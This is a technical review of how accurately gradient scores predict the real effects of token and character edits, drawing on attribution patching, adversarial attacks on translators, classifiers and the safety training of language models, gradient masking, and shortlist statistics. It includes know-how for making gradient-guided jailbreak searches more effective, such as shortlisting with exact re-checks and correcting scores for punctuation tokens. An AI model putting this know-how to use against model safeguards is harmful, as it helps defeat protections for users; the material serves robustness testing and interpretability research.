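The error in a gradient estimate seems to depend more on the layers after an edit than on the edited component itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared two sources of curvature: the non-linearity of the component that changes and the response of the network after it. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When a token changes, every layer of the model comes after the edit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that gradient estimates inside a language model were generally good, with notable exceptions in the early layers, which are closest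 to the token embeddings.

An older measurement on Llama-2-7B-Chat is consistent with this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, randomly changed tokens in a prompt and projected the resulting hidden states onto the loss gradient, layer by layer. After layer 14, the projections had a correlation above 0.8 with the loss, but at a middle layer the correlation was very weak for the hidden states of the edited tokens themselves. By the later layers, the model has already computed much of the edit's effect and passed it to other positions, whereas a gradient score at the input has to predict all of this.

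Gentler changes are easier to predict. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank the vector of one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. Across eight worked solutions to maths problems, the median fall was within about 10% of the linear prediction. Errors in individual cases could still be large, and shrinking a vector preserves its direction, while replacing a token usually changes that direction completely.

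### Gradient ranks and real improvements in Gemma 2 2B

Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks actual token replacements in Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature, to find out what the feature responds to, rather than trying to make the model fail. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's activations down into many directions, with only a few active at a time. The real effect of a replacement is the change it causes in the feature's activation, which the gradient estimates just as it would estimate a change in loss.

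The test used 50 features, ten from each of five levels of difficulty. Cardoso and colleagues had already run Greedy Coordinate Gradient on six prompts in parallel for each feature. They now took the two that had ended with the highest and lowest activation, went back to the versions recorded along the way, and tried new replacements from three sources:

| Source of candidates | Gradient ranks of the replacements that raised the activation |
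|---|---|
| 64 from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens | Spread almost evenly over the 1,024, but with the largest gains concentrated at the best ranks |
| 64 from the model's own predictions of likely tokens | Many at the best ranks, an even spread in the middle and a second cluster at the worst ranks |
| Uniform random draws from the vocabulary | More at better ranks |

The recorded prompts stayed fixed, so a success with one kind of candidate couldn't change the prompts on which the others were tested. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient score has a poor signal-to-noise ratio, but that its top-ranked replacements are occasionally exceptionally good.

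The even spread over the 1,024 best-ranked tokens is consistent with a weak but useful ranking. Those tokens make up only 0.4% of the vocabulary and all have very good scores, so such a ranking would produce a nearly flat count among them.

To see this, suppose that scores and real effects are normally distributed over the whole vocabulary, with a correlation of only 0.2, and that 5% of all tokens would improve the prompt. Here are the best and worst eighths of the slice, with scores and effects measured in standard deviations from the mean:

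| Tokens | Average score | Improve the prompt | Have an effect above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–128 | 3.55 | 17% | 0.98% |
| Ranks 897–1,024 | 2.67 | 13% | 0.59% |
| Whole vocabulary | 0 | 5% | 0.13% |

The success rate falls only from 17% to 13% across the slice, so a histogram could easily look flat, but even the worst eighth succeeds more than twice as often as random draws. As in the real experiment, very large effects are more concentrated at the best ranks than ordinary improvements are.

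The random draws are the best evidence about the whole vocabulary. They land in every range of ranks equally often, so a range with more improvements has a higher success rate. Since improvements were more common at better ranks, the score carries some information about which tokens are worth trying.

The cluster at the worst ranks is harder to interpret, because the candidates came from the model's predictions. If likely tokens often have bad gradient ranks, many improvements could appear there even if candidates at those ranks succeed no more often than others. Cardoso and colleagues found that these tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. Whatever the success rate, the improvements were real, and a gradient shortlist would have missed them.

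The counts also combine results from many features and prompts. Prompts that barely activate their feature are easy to improve, so they may account for most of the successes. As in the translation test, the totals can't show how well the score ranks the edits to a single prompt.

Work on text recovery also suggests that gradients carry information about the whole vocabulary. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovers a text from a model's hidden states one token at a time, trying tokens until one reproduces the hidden state. Trying them in a gradient-guided order tends to find the right token in far fewer attempts.

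This order isn't quite the order of the gradient scores. The method starts from an embedding e, takes a gradient step to e − γh, and ranks each token b by its distance from that point. Here h is the gradient and γ the size of the step. Expanding the squared distance gives

|E(b) − e + γh|² = 2γ(E(b) − e) · h + |E(b) − e|² + γ²|h|²

The last term is the same for every token. Dividing the rest by 2γ leaves the gradient score plus |E(b) − e|²/(2γ), and the method favours tokens with a low sum. The extra term penalises distant tokens, where a linear estimate is less reliable. It has the same form as the bound on the linearisation error, with L = 1/γ. The method's success is therefore evidence for the gradient score with a distance penalty, and the score without the penalty might do worse.

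### How far a soft token can move

A soft token is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. Unlike a real token, it can change by a small amount, so researchers can gradually increase the step size and see where the linear estimate becomes inaccurate.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, did this with FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial text and has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. They used 190 sentences that the model classified correctly. The weights in each mixture came from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers, called logits, into positive weights that add up to 1.

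For each sentence, they drew 32 random directions in which to change the logits. They then calculated which combination of these directions should, according to the linear estimate, push the sentence furthest towards another class. They moved the soft tokens in that direction and compared the predicted and actual changes in the gap between the model's raw outputs for the two classes. The step size was the distance the sentence moved in the embedding space of Sentence-BERT, a second model that represents meaning.

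On average, the real change followed the linear estimate closely up to a step of about 0.03, then fell below it. For a typical sentence, the error at small steps grew with the square of the step, as expected from curvature. In a separate experiment, every paraphrase was at least about 0.25 away from its original sentence, eight times the step at which the estimate began to fail.

For larger steps, the linear estimate was too high. In the 2018 translation test, by contrast, the estimated increases were less spread out than the real ones. The results are compatible because the softmax adds a source of error that an ordinary gradient score doesn't have. If a token has 42% of the weight at a position, the slope of the softmax is 0.42 × 0.58. When the token's logit rises by 4, the linear estimate therefore adds 0.42 × 0.58 × 4 ≈ 0.97 to its weight. The real increase is only 0.56, because a weight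 can't exceed 1. The estimate is 1.75 times the real increase even if the model's output is perfectly linear in the weights.

A gradient score for a real replacement avoids this kind of saturation because it shifts all the weight directly from the old token to the new one. The score can still be too high for other reasons, such as saturation inside the network. The FinBERT test also measured raw outputs instead of a loss, so it left out the convexity of the loss, which tends to make estimates too low when the model starts out confident and correct.

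The soft tokens also started far from real text, with only 42% of the weight at each position on the original token and the rest spread evenly over the other 30,521 tokens. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari chose this mixture because the softmax hardly responds to small changes when almost all the weight is on one token. Neither the start nor the end of a step was a real sentence, so the limit of 0.03 doesn't apply to full token replacements.

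The same paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.58 between a linear index of how hard a sentence is to attack and the size of the smallest paraphrase that changed its classification. This is close to the 0.61 from translation and has a similar limitation, because it was calculated across 184 sentences rather than across edits to one sentence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also based the index on measurements of how real paraphrases moved the two models' embeddings, rather than on gradients, and assumed that these movements could be added together.

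### Rank correlations within a prompt

The closest recent measurements within single prompts rank a model's internal components instead of possible token replacements. In their factual tests, Zhang and Wang replace the third token of a prompt with a random token, which changes the output of every attention head that reads it. They then ask how much each head's change alone would alter the log-probability of the correct next token.

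Zhang and Wang report Kendall correlations between the gradient estimates and the exact effects. A Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The reported values ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma 2 2B on factual prompts, so the gradient estimates put about 68% to 86% of pairs in the right order.

The high figure for Gemma 2 2B, in which Cardoso and colleagues found token scores so noisy, shows that one kind of gradient estimate can work well in a model where another works poorly. When one token changes, a head's output may change only slightly, whereas the token's own embedding is replaced entirely. A few hundred heads are also easier to rank than 256,000 tokens, most of which may have similar effects.

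The estimates can be far off in size even when the overall ranking is good. On the same factual prompts, the average error for the five components with the largest real effects was 52% of the range of real effects. Important components can also be ranked too low. In a test on identifying names, one attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect, but its gradient estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranked 27th.

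Results from one model may not hold for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient estimates with exact effects in two models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.10 for π0.5, so an attacker who relied on gradients for π0.5 would be choosing almost at random.

A fitted line can also give a misleading picture of the errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared exact effects with gradient estimates for connections between components. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper took to mean that the estimates were too large by a factor of about two. But the slope of such a line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the exact effects to the spread of the estimates. The estimates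 explained 27% of the variance, a correlation of 0.52, so the two spreads were almost equal. Connections with high estimates did tend to have about half the predicted effect, but scatter is enough to explain this. Halving every estimate would have made the estimates less spread out than the exact effects.

The sign of a score may be unreliable too. Wu and colleagues use gradient scores to divide a reward among the tokens of a reasoning step. Training worked better when they used only the magnitudes of the scores. They suggest this was because positive and negative scores were out of balance within a step, but frequent sign errors could also explain it.

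Some of the error is predictable enough to correct. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many of the errors within a prompt have the same sign. They measured the exact effects of a small sample of components, took the median error and added it to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computation on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

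The same correction would do little for someone choosing a token, since a shared offset doesn't change the order of the untested tokens, but a correction that differs between tokens could. Zhang and colleagues also found that the errors for each component tend to be similar across prompts of the same task. By learning a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, they cut the error in its estimated average effect on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. The results for punctuation and formatting tokens in Cardoso and colleagues' experiment suggest that some tokens have recurring errors too. Measuring every token in Gemma's vocabulary on 100 prompts would take 25.6 million runs, but measuring 300 common punctuation and formatting tokens would take 30,000. If the gradient consistently underestimates the effects of these tokens, an attacker could raise their scores before drawing up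 the shortlist.

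## What attack results reveal about the estimate

Few papers compare gradient scores with the actual change in loss from each edit, but many use the scores to attack a model and report the damage. Their results test the scores indirectly. If edits chosen by score do more harm than the same number of random edits, the scores must carry some information about which edits are harmful.

A comparison between gradient-chosen and random edits is fair only if both get the same re-check. Many attacks run the model on each edit in a shortlist and keep the best, which can find a successful edit even if the gradient score is useless. If 5% of all single edits would change a classifier's prediction, one random edit succeeds 5% of the time, but testing 50 random edits and keeping the best succeeds 92% of the time. An experiment that compares a re-checked gradient shortlist with a single random edit therefore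 can't separate the score's contribution from that of the re-check.

### Editing every word of a translation

The translation study that produced the 0.61 correlation avoids this problem, because its simplest attack has no re-check. Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word of each sentence once, using the edit with the best gradient score in that word, and compared this with random edits of the same type. The table shows the BLEU scores of the resulting translations into English, so lower numbers mean more damage:

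| Edit | German, by score | German, random | French, by score | French, random | Czech, by score | Czech, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.50 | 6.87 | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.31 | 6.09 |
| Insertion | 3.91 | 4.31 | 4.74 | 4.85 | 4.66 | 5.86 |
| Deletion | 5.63 | 5.73 | 4.99 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.94 | 4.74 | 4.87 | 5.20 | 6.05 | 5.82 |

The score helped most with flips, lowering BLEU by an average of 2.3 points more than random choice across the three languages. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the number of options. A six-letter word has hundreds of possible flips but only six deletions and five swaps, so even a perfect score would have few deletions or swaps to rank.

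Random swaps did slightly more damage than scored ones in German and Czech, and slightly less in French. The differences are 0.2 to 0.3 points and were reported without error margins, so the score brought no clear benefit for swaps, but these results don't show that it is misleading.

For insertions, the score's advantage over random choice was only 0.4 points in German and 0.1 in French. The number of options can't explain this, because an insertion offers at least as many letters as a flip. One possible reason is that the score for an insertion adds up the estimated effects of several replacements from a single gradient and misses their interactions. Another is that random insertions already did so much damage that the score could add little.

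This second problem affects the whole table. The unedited German sentences scored 31.8 BLEU, so random flips did about nine-tenths as much damage as scored flips. BLEU also can't fall much further once a translation is gibberish, although the loss, which the score estimates, can keep rising. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that general damage is a poor way to compare attackers on such a brittle system.

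### Attacks aimed at one word

They therefore narrowed the attacker's goal to removing one chosen word from the translation while leaving the rest intact. The loss now covers only that word. The attacker makes the highest-scoring edit in the sentence, computes a new gradient and repeats, changing at most 20% of the characters. The random attacker picks one of the four types of edit and applies it at a random place.

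The gap between the gradient and random attackers was much wider than before. In successful attacks on German sentences, the gradient attacker needed 1.9 character changes on average and the random attacker needed 6.5. The figures were 1.9 and 7.7 for French, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. The gradient attacker also succeeded more often. These averages leave out failures, and the random attacker's successes were probably on easier sentences, so the true gap may be larger. The gradient attacker ran the model about a quarter as often, but the two attacks took about the same time because the gradient attacker also had to run backward passes and sort scores.

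This is good evidence that the score is informative, but it may mostly indicate where to edit. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and any edit to one particular word removes the target word. An attacker allowed 20 random edits would succeed 64% of the time, after 8.8 edits on average. An attacker who knew which word to edit would need only one edit, even if the letter were chosen at random. A gradient that identifies the right word but ranks the letters at random could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the experiment.

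A harder version of the attack tries to replace the target word with another chosen word. For this version, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search that kept five versions of the sentence. They ranked each possible next edit by the exact loss after the previous edits plus the gradient score of the new one. They found that this worked better than HotFlip's method of adding up the gradient scores of all the edits. The improvement suggests that errors in the individual scores had accumulated over the series of edits, and that measuring the loss after each edit removed some of them.

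### Random tokens at the same positions

The more recent *How Perturbations Propagate* attacks four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models on 300 Wikipedia passages. The attack picks 5% or 30% of the positions at random, so the gradient only helps to choose the new tokens. At each position, it shortlists the 50 tokens with the best gradient scores, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that raises the loss most, if any does. The control puts a random token at every position that the attack changed.

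The table gives the average loss per token after each treatment:

| Model | 5%, attack | 5%, random | Difference | 30%, attack | 30%, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.57 | 11.03 | 8.52 | 2.51 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 0.53 | 9.87 | 8.41 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 0.65 | 10.68 | 8.35 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 0.60 | 10.34 | 8.29 | 2.05 |
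| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 0.59 | 10.09 | 8.87 | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.56 | 9.80 | 8.61 | 1.19 |

The attack did more damage than the control in all twelve comparisons. Both edited the same positions, so the difference must come from the choice of tokens. But the attack chose each token using up to 50 exact tests, while the control used the first token it drew.

A further test on the smallest GPT-2, with 30% of the positions edited, helps to separate the two contributions by varying the length of the shortlist. With one token on the shortlist, the re-check could only accept or reject it, and the loss was 8.91. With 100 tokens, the loss was 11.65. Random tokens gave 8.52, so the top-scored token alone accounts for 0.39 of the 2.51 advantage in the main experiment, or about a sixth. The rest appeared only when the attack could choose among several candidates by their real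 effects.

The score also selected the 50 candidates, so it may deserve more than a sixth of the credit. Testing this would require a control that applies the same re-check to 50 random tokens. For a rough estimate of how that control would have done, assume that the effects of all the tokens at a position are normally distributed and that effects at different positions add up. The unedited loss of 3.92 and the results for random tokens and for shortlists of 1 and 50 then imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between scores and real effects at a given position. Fifty random tokens with a re-check would have reached a loss of about 10.7, not far below the 11.03 of the gradient shortlist.

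This calculation uses a crude model that ignores interactions between edits and predicts a loss of 11.3 for a shortlist of 100, somewhat below the actual 11.65. Even so, these results are compatible with a score that carries very little information about which token to choose. The score could still be good for choosing positions, which this experiment didn't test.

### Replacing the gradient with a guess

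Another way to test how much the score matters is to make it less accurate and see whether the attack becomes less effective. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, though their aim was to save the time spent on backward passes. They fitted a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state during the forward pass. They compared exact and predicted gradients as sources of candidate tokens for attacks on the safety training of three language models. In both versions, the attack chose among the candidates by their exact losses.

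The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each version succeeded, on two standard test sets:

| Model and test set | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60 | 69 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21 | 21 |

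The predicted gradient did about as well as the exact one, and their confidence intervals overlap. But the intervals are wide, about 5 points either way for Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench and 10 on JailbreakBench, so a moderate loss of effectiveness could have gone unnoticed.

Ciosek and colleagues explain that the prediction only has to get enough useful replacements onto the shortlist, so it doesn't have to be exact. This fits the noisy rankings that Cardoso and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. If the exact gradient already orders the candidates poorly, some extra error should make little difference.

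The results are also compatible with the re-check accounting for nearly all of the attack's success, in which case almost any source of candidates would do. The experiment's random baseline can't rule this out. It succeeded on only 5.9% of the HarmBench prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, but it inserts random tokens without any search and has no exact losses to select by. As Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't a version of the attack with random candidates. The comparison therefore shows that an attack with a re-check can tolerate an imprecise score, but not how imprecise the score can get before it stops being useful.

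### Training on the top-scored edit

Adversarial training needs new examples at every step, so skipping the re-check is attractive. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) skips it when training language models to be more tolerant of typing errors. Its method, SDBN-h, picks a type of character edit at random, such as deleting or doubling a letter, lists every way of applying it to the text, and trains on the version with the highest gradient score. Part of each training batch gets these edits, and the rest gets small continuous changes to the embeddings.

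They tested it on BLESS, a task that asks how two words are related in meaning, with 1,000 training examples. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | Unedited | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Continuous changes only | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Random noise in embeddings | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
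| SDBN-h | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

SDBN-h improved accuracy on misspelt words by 4 to 6 points, with almost no loss on correctly spelt ones. But it was the only method compared that trained on misspelt words, and its training included all three kinds of error in the test. A model trained on randomly chosen misspellings might have improved just as much.

The score may also be unreliable here. Deleting the "a" from "card" splits one familiar token into two rare ones, "c" and "rd", and moves every later token by one place. Cohen and colleagues point out that such edits land far from the original text in embedding space, yet they treat character edits as small enough for a linear estimate. For a third method, which trains on paraphrases and other variants written by a language model, they decided the changes might be too large for the gradient and computed the real loss of each variant instead.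 A training step took 212 milliseconds with this method and 171 with SDBN-h, so computing the real loss for a handful of top-scored misspellings might have been practical too.

The older translation study did include training on random edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one model on random character edits and another on edits chosen by score, with the same mixture of flips, insertions, deletions and swaps. These are the BLEU scores for German:

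| Training | Unedited | Natural misspellings | Keyboard typos | Random edits | Edits chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.8 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Random edits | 28.3 | 20.2 | 23.8 | 27.4 | 10.8 |
| Edits chosen by score | 31.8 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 26.5 |

Training on edits chosen by score gave the better translation model, but training on random edits achieved two-thirds of its gain on natural misspellings and 85% of its gain on keyboard typos. If the same holds for SDBN-h, most of its improvement would have come from training on misspellings of any kind. The score may not explain all of the remaining advantage in translation. The model trained on random edits lost 3.5 points on unedited text, perhaps because its training included less of it, and this could also have lowered its other results.

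In the last two columns, the model trained on random edits scored 27.4 when tested on more random edits, but only 10.8 when the edits were chosen by score. The French and Czech models showed the same pattern. The first experiment on this system couldn't show this difference because random edits had already ruined most translations. Some of the additional damage may come from making more changes, since for this model the researchers applied the scored edits to sentences that already contained random ones. If the two tests had used the same number of edits, this result would have been the clearest sign in the study that the score finds unusually harmful edits.

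### When a failed attack looks like robustness

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, however the attacker found it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either the model is robust or the gradient may have pointed to the wrong edits. In Ebrahimi's comparison of searches on news sentences, a tester relying on the gradient search would have concluded that 66% of the sentences were safe from a single flip, but the exact search showed that at most 41% were.

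Research on image classifiers has studied this problem, known as gradient masking, in more detail. The perturbations there are continuous, so an attacker can take a small step, compute a new gradient and take another. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared such attacks with attacks that take one large step. One network classified 78% of unedited images correctly, and 73% after a single step that changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. An attack with many small steps and the same limit on the total change to each pixel reduced its accuracy to 0%.

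For another network, the one-step attack with a limit of 16 levels raised accuracy from 71% to 88.5%, while many small steps again reduced accuracy to 0%. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient and found that in such networks the loss rises steeply close to the original image and then drops. A linear estimate extends the initial rise, so it predicts that the one-step attack will do great damage when it does none.

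Both networks had trained on examples from one-step attacks, and they had learned to defeat the attack without becoming robust. Training on edits chosen by score could in principle have the same result. The translation model trained this way scored 26.5 against new edits, but Ebrahimi and colleagues chose those edits with the same one-shot method as in training. The model also handled keyboard typos better, which shows that some of the improvement was real. These results don't show whether it would withstand a search with exact losses.

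Gomes also tried to detect masking by measuring linearisation error. Gomes used the gradient to predict the network's raw output for its chosen class on a perturbed image, then divided the size of the error by the size of the actual output. With perturbations of 8 brightness levels, this relative error was 3.4 and 11.3 for the two networks described above, and below 0.7 for nine published defences that showed no signs of masking. But it was also between 3.9 and 5.4 for undefended networks, which one-step attacks fooled on most images.

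A large linearisation error therefore does not prove that gradient attacks will fail. Gomes had more success with metrics that compare directions, such as the angle between the changes made by a one-step attack and a multi-step attack.

Taking many steps doesn't always solve the problem. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and gets a reward if it is right. They compared these with ordinary classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the accuracy of each under several attacks:

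| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Standard gradient attack, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Adaptive gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Random search without gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made to fool the ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Most attacks show almost no difference in robustness between the classifier trained by reinforcement learning and the ordinary one, although the standard attack makes the first seem far more robust. Damaging images still existed for that classifier, but the gradient no longer led the standard attack to them. Zou and colleagues found that its gradients were smaller and kept changing direction. The gradients at successive steps of the attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 for the ordinary classifier, so they pointed in similar directions. The similarity was about −0.2 for the classifier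 trained by reinforcement learning, so each step tended to undo part of the one before.

These figures can't be applied to text or graphs, but the risk of a misleading gradient may well be greater there. An attacker who replaces a letter has to estimate the effect of the whole change from one gradient. One-step attacks on images do the same, and they were the easiest to mislead.

The checks that exposed the image classifiers have counterparts for discrete edits. A tester can try edits that fooled another model, or run a search that uses only exact losses, as EvA does for graph networks. Random edits are simpler still, provided that the tester re-checks them in the same way as the gradient's candidates. A sample of 100 random flips to a text has a 95% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 3%. If the most damaging flip in the sample regularly does more harm than the flip with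 the highest gradient score, a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that the model is robust.

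## How accurate a ranking must be to choose an edit

A tester looking for the most damaging edit to a text may have thousands of candidates but time to run the model on only a few dozen. A moderate correlation between gradient scores and real loss changes may be good enough, depending on how the tester uses the scores.

A simple statistical model shows how much the choice of edit depends on the ranking's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 independent candidates have scores and real loss changes that are jointly normal. Both quantities then follow bell curves, and the real change is a linear function of the score plus normal noise of constant spread. Real edits won't fit these assumptions exactly, so the results are only illustrative.

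### What a correlation is worth

In this model, everything depends on the Pearson correlation ρ between scores and real changes. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the formula for the Spearman correlation of a large normal sample, and Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, derive the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order:

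Spearman correlation = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

share of pairs in the right order = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

A Spearman correlation of 0.61, as in the 2018 translation test, then corresponds to ρ = 2 sin(0.61π/6) ≈ 0.628 and to 72% of pairs in the right order. That test compared different sentences, rather than edits to one sentence, so 0.61 is only an example of a moderate correlation here.

Let e(n) be the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

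e(n) ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This gives 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 2.25 for n = 50. The best of the 1,000 edits is therefore expected to raise the loss by 3.24 standard deviations more than the average edit does. For an attacker who simply makes the top-scored edit, Lee and colleagues prove that

expected gain over the average edit = ρ · e(n)

in standard deviations of the real changes. They study AI agents that write many programs and have to guess which will work best without running them all. They point out that geneticists use the same equation to predict how much selective breeding will change a trait.

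Re-checking a shortlist exactly is harder to analyse. Nagaraja and David (1994), in *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics*, studied the best true value among the k candidates with the highest scores. The shortlist figures below are numerical approximations, in standard deviations above the average edit. Computing the gradient counts as three runs of the model.

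| How the attacker chooses | Model runs | ρ = 0.63 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, no re-check | 3 | 2.04 | 0.65 |
| Best of 50 random edits, exact re-check | 50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best of the 10 top-scored edits, exact re-check | 13 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Best of the 50 top-scored edits, exact re-check | 53 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Best of all 1,000 edits | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

A gradient score that correlates only moderately with actual damage is a weak guide for choosing a single edit. With ρ = 0.63, the top-scored edit does about as much damage as the best of 30 random edits. With ρ = 0.2, it does less damage than the best of three random edits (0.85 standard deviations above the mean). Testing those three edits takes no more computation than computing the gradient.

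The same moderate correlation works well for choosing a shortlist. Re-checking the 50 top-scored edits achieves 97% of the best possible gain with about a twentieth of the computation needed to check every edit. The shortlisted edits average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and choosing the best of them adds about 1.8 more. The re-check contributes more than the gradient does because the shortlisted edits still differ widely in ways the score didn't predict.

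How accurate a ranking must be therefore depends heavily on whether its top candidates are re-checked. Without a re-check, achieving 90% of the best possible gain requires a ρ of 0.9, which means putting 86% of pairs in the right order. With a re-checked shortlist of 50, a ρ of about 0.4 is enough. An unchecked pick needs a ρ of 0.69 just to match re-checking 50 random edits.

Even a very weak score is worth using to shortlist edits. The gradient takes as much computation as testing three random edits, and testing 53 random edits instead of 50 raises the expected result by only 0.02. A gradient shortlist of 50 gains that much if ρ is just over 0.01, and about 0.2 if ρ is 0.1, which is roughly the figure implied by the GPT-2 experiment with random tokens.

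### Longer lists of candidates

Having more candidates does little to make up for a poor ranking. In Lee and colleagues' example, a method that orders 61.5% of pairs correctly has to choose from 907 candidates to match one that orders 79.4% correctly and chooses from eight. This is because e(n), the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 candidates to the 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary raises it only from 3.24 to 4.59.

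A fixed-length shortlist also becomes less effective as the vocabulary grows. With ρ = 0.2, re-checking the 50 top-scored edits achieves 81% of the best possible gain when there are 1,000 candidates, but only about 65% when there are 256,000. With ρ = 0.63, the share falls from 97% to about 91%. An attacker with a weak score and a large vocabulary therefore needs a longer shortlist.

Joshi and Nagaraja (1995), in *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics*, indicate how long a shortlist should be for normal data, so that its best value is close to the best overall. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (2022) offers an alternative that assumes no particular distribution. Its algorithms search for the smallest shortlist that contains a desired expected number of good candidates with high probability. A tester could calibrate such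 a method with exact results from earlier texts, as long as the new texts resemble them.

### Why the top-scored edit disappoints

The edit with the highest score usually ranks first partly because its real effect is large and partly because its score is too high. Its real effect therefore tends to be less extreme than its score, which statisticians call regression towards the mean. The top score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean score, but the real effect of that edit averages only 2.04 standard deviations above the mean effect for ρ = 0.63, and 0.65 for ρ = 0.2.

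The result for any one text can be quite different from the average. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, gives the standard formula for the variance:

variance of the top-scored edit's real effect = (1 − ρ²) + ρ² · (variance of the top score)

Another of Balakrishnan and colleagues' approximations gives the top score among 1,000 a standard deviation of 0.35. The real effect of the top-scored edit therefore has a standard deviation of 0.81 when ρ = 0.63, and that edit is almost never worse than the average edit. When ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.98, and the top-scored edit is worse than the average edit about a quarter of the time.

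The top-scored edit is also rarely the best one. With ρ = 0.63 and 1,000 candidates, they are the same edit only about 9% of the time. In simulations reported in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, ρ had to be 0.92 for the two to match half the time, even with only 193 candidates. For any correlation below 1, the chance of a match falls towards 1/n as the number of candidates grows. Missing the best edit matters most when it does far more damage than all the others, and matters little when many are nearly as good. The shortlist of 50 contains the best edit about 69% of the time when ρ = 0.63 and about 16% of the time when ρ = 0.2, compared with 5% for 50 random edits.

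### When the scores aren't normal

The normal model overestimates the gain from a single pick if a few scores are wildly wrong. Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates have enormous scores unrelated to their real effects, and the rest follow the model with ρ = 0.63. The Spearman correlation only falls from 0.61 to 0.60, but the top-scored edit is now always one of the ten, so its expected gain falls from 2.04 to 0. The 50-edit shortlist loses ten places to these candidates, but the expected gain of its best edit falls only from 3.14 to 3.12.

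Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this problem for systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score from a reward model. They assume that the score is the real value plus an independent error and that real values lie within a limited range. As the number of candidates grows, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur:

- With normal errors, the real value of the top-scored candidate keeps rising towards the best possible.
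- With Laplace errors, whose tails are heavier than a normal distribution's, it levels off below the best possible.
- With heavier tails still, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually falls back to the average of all candidates.

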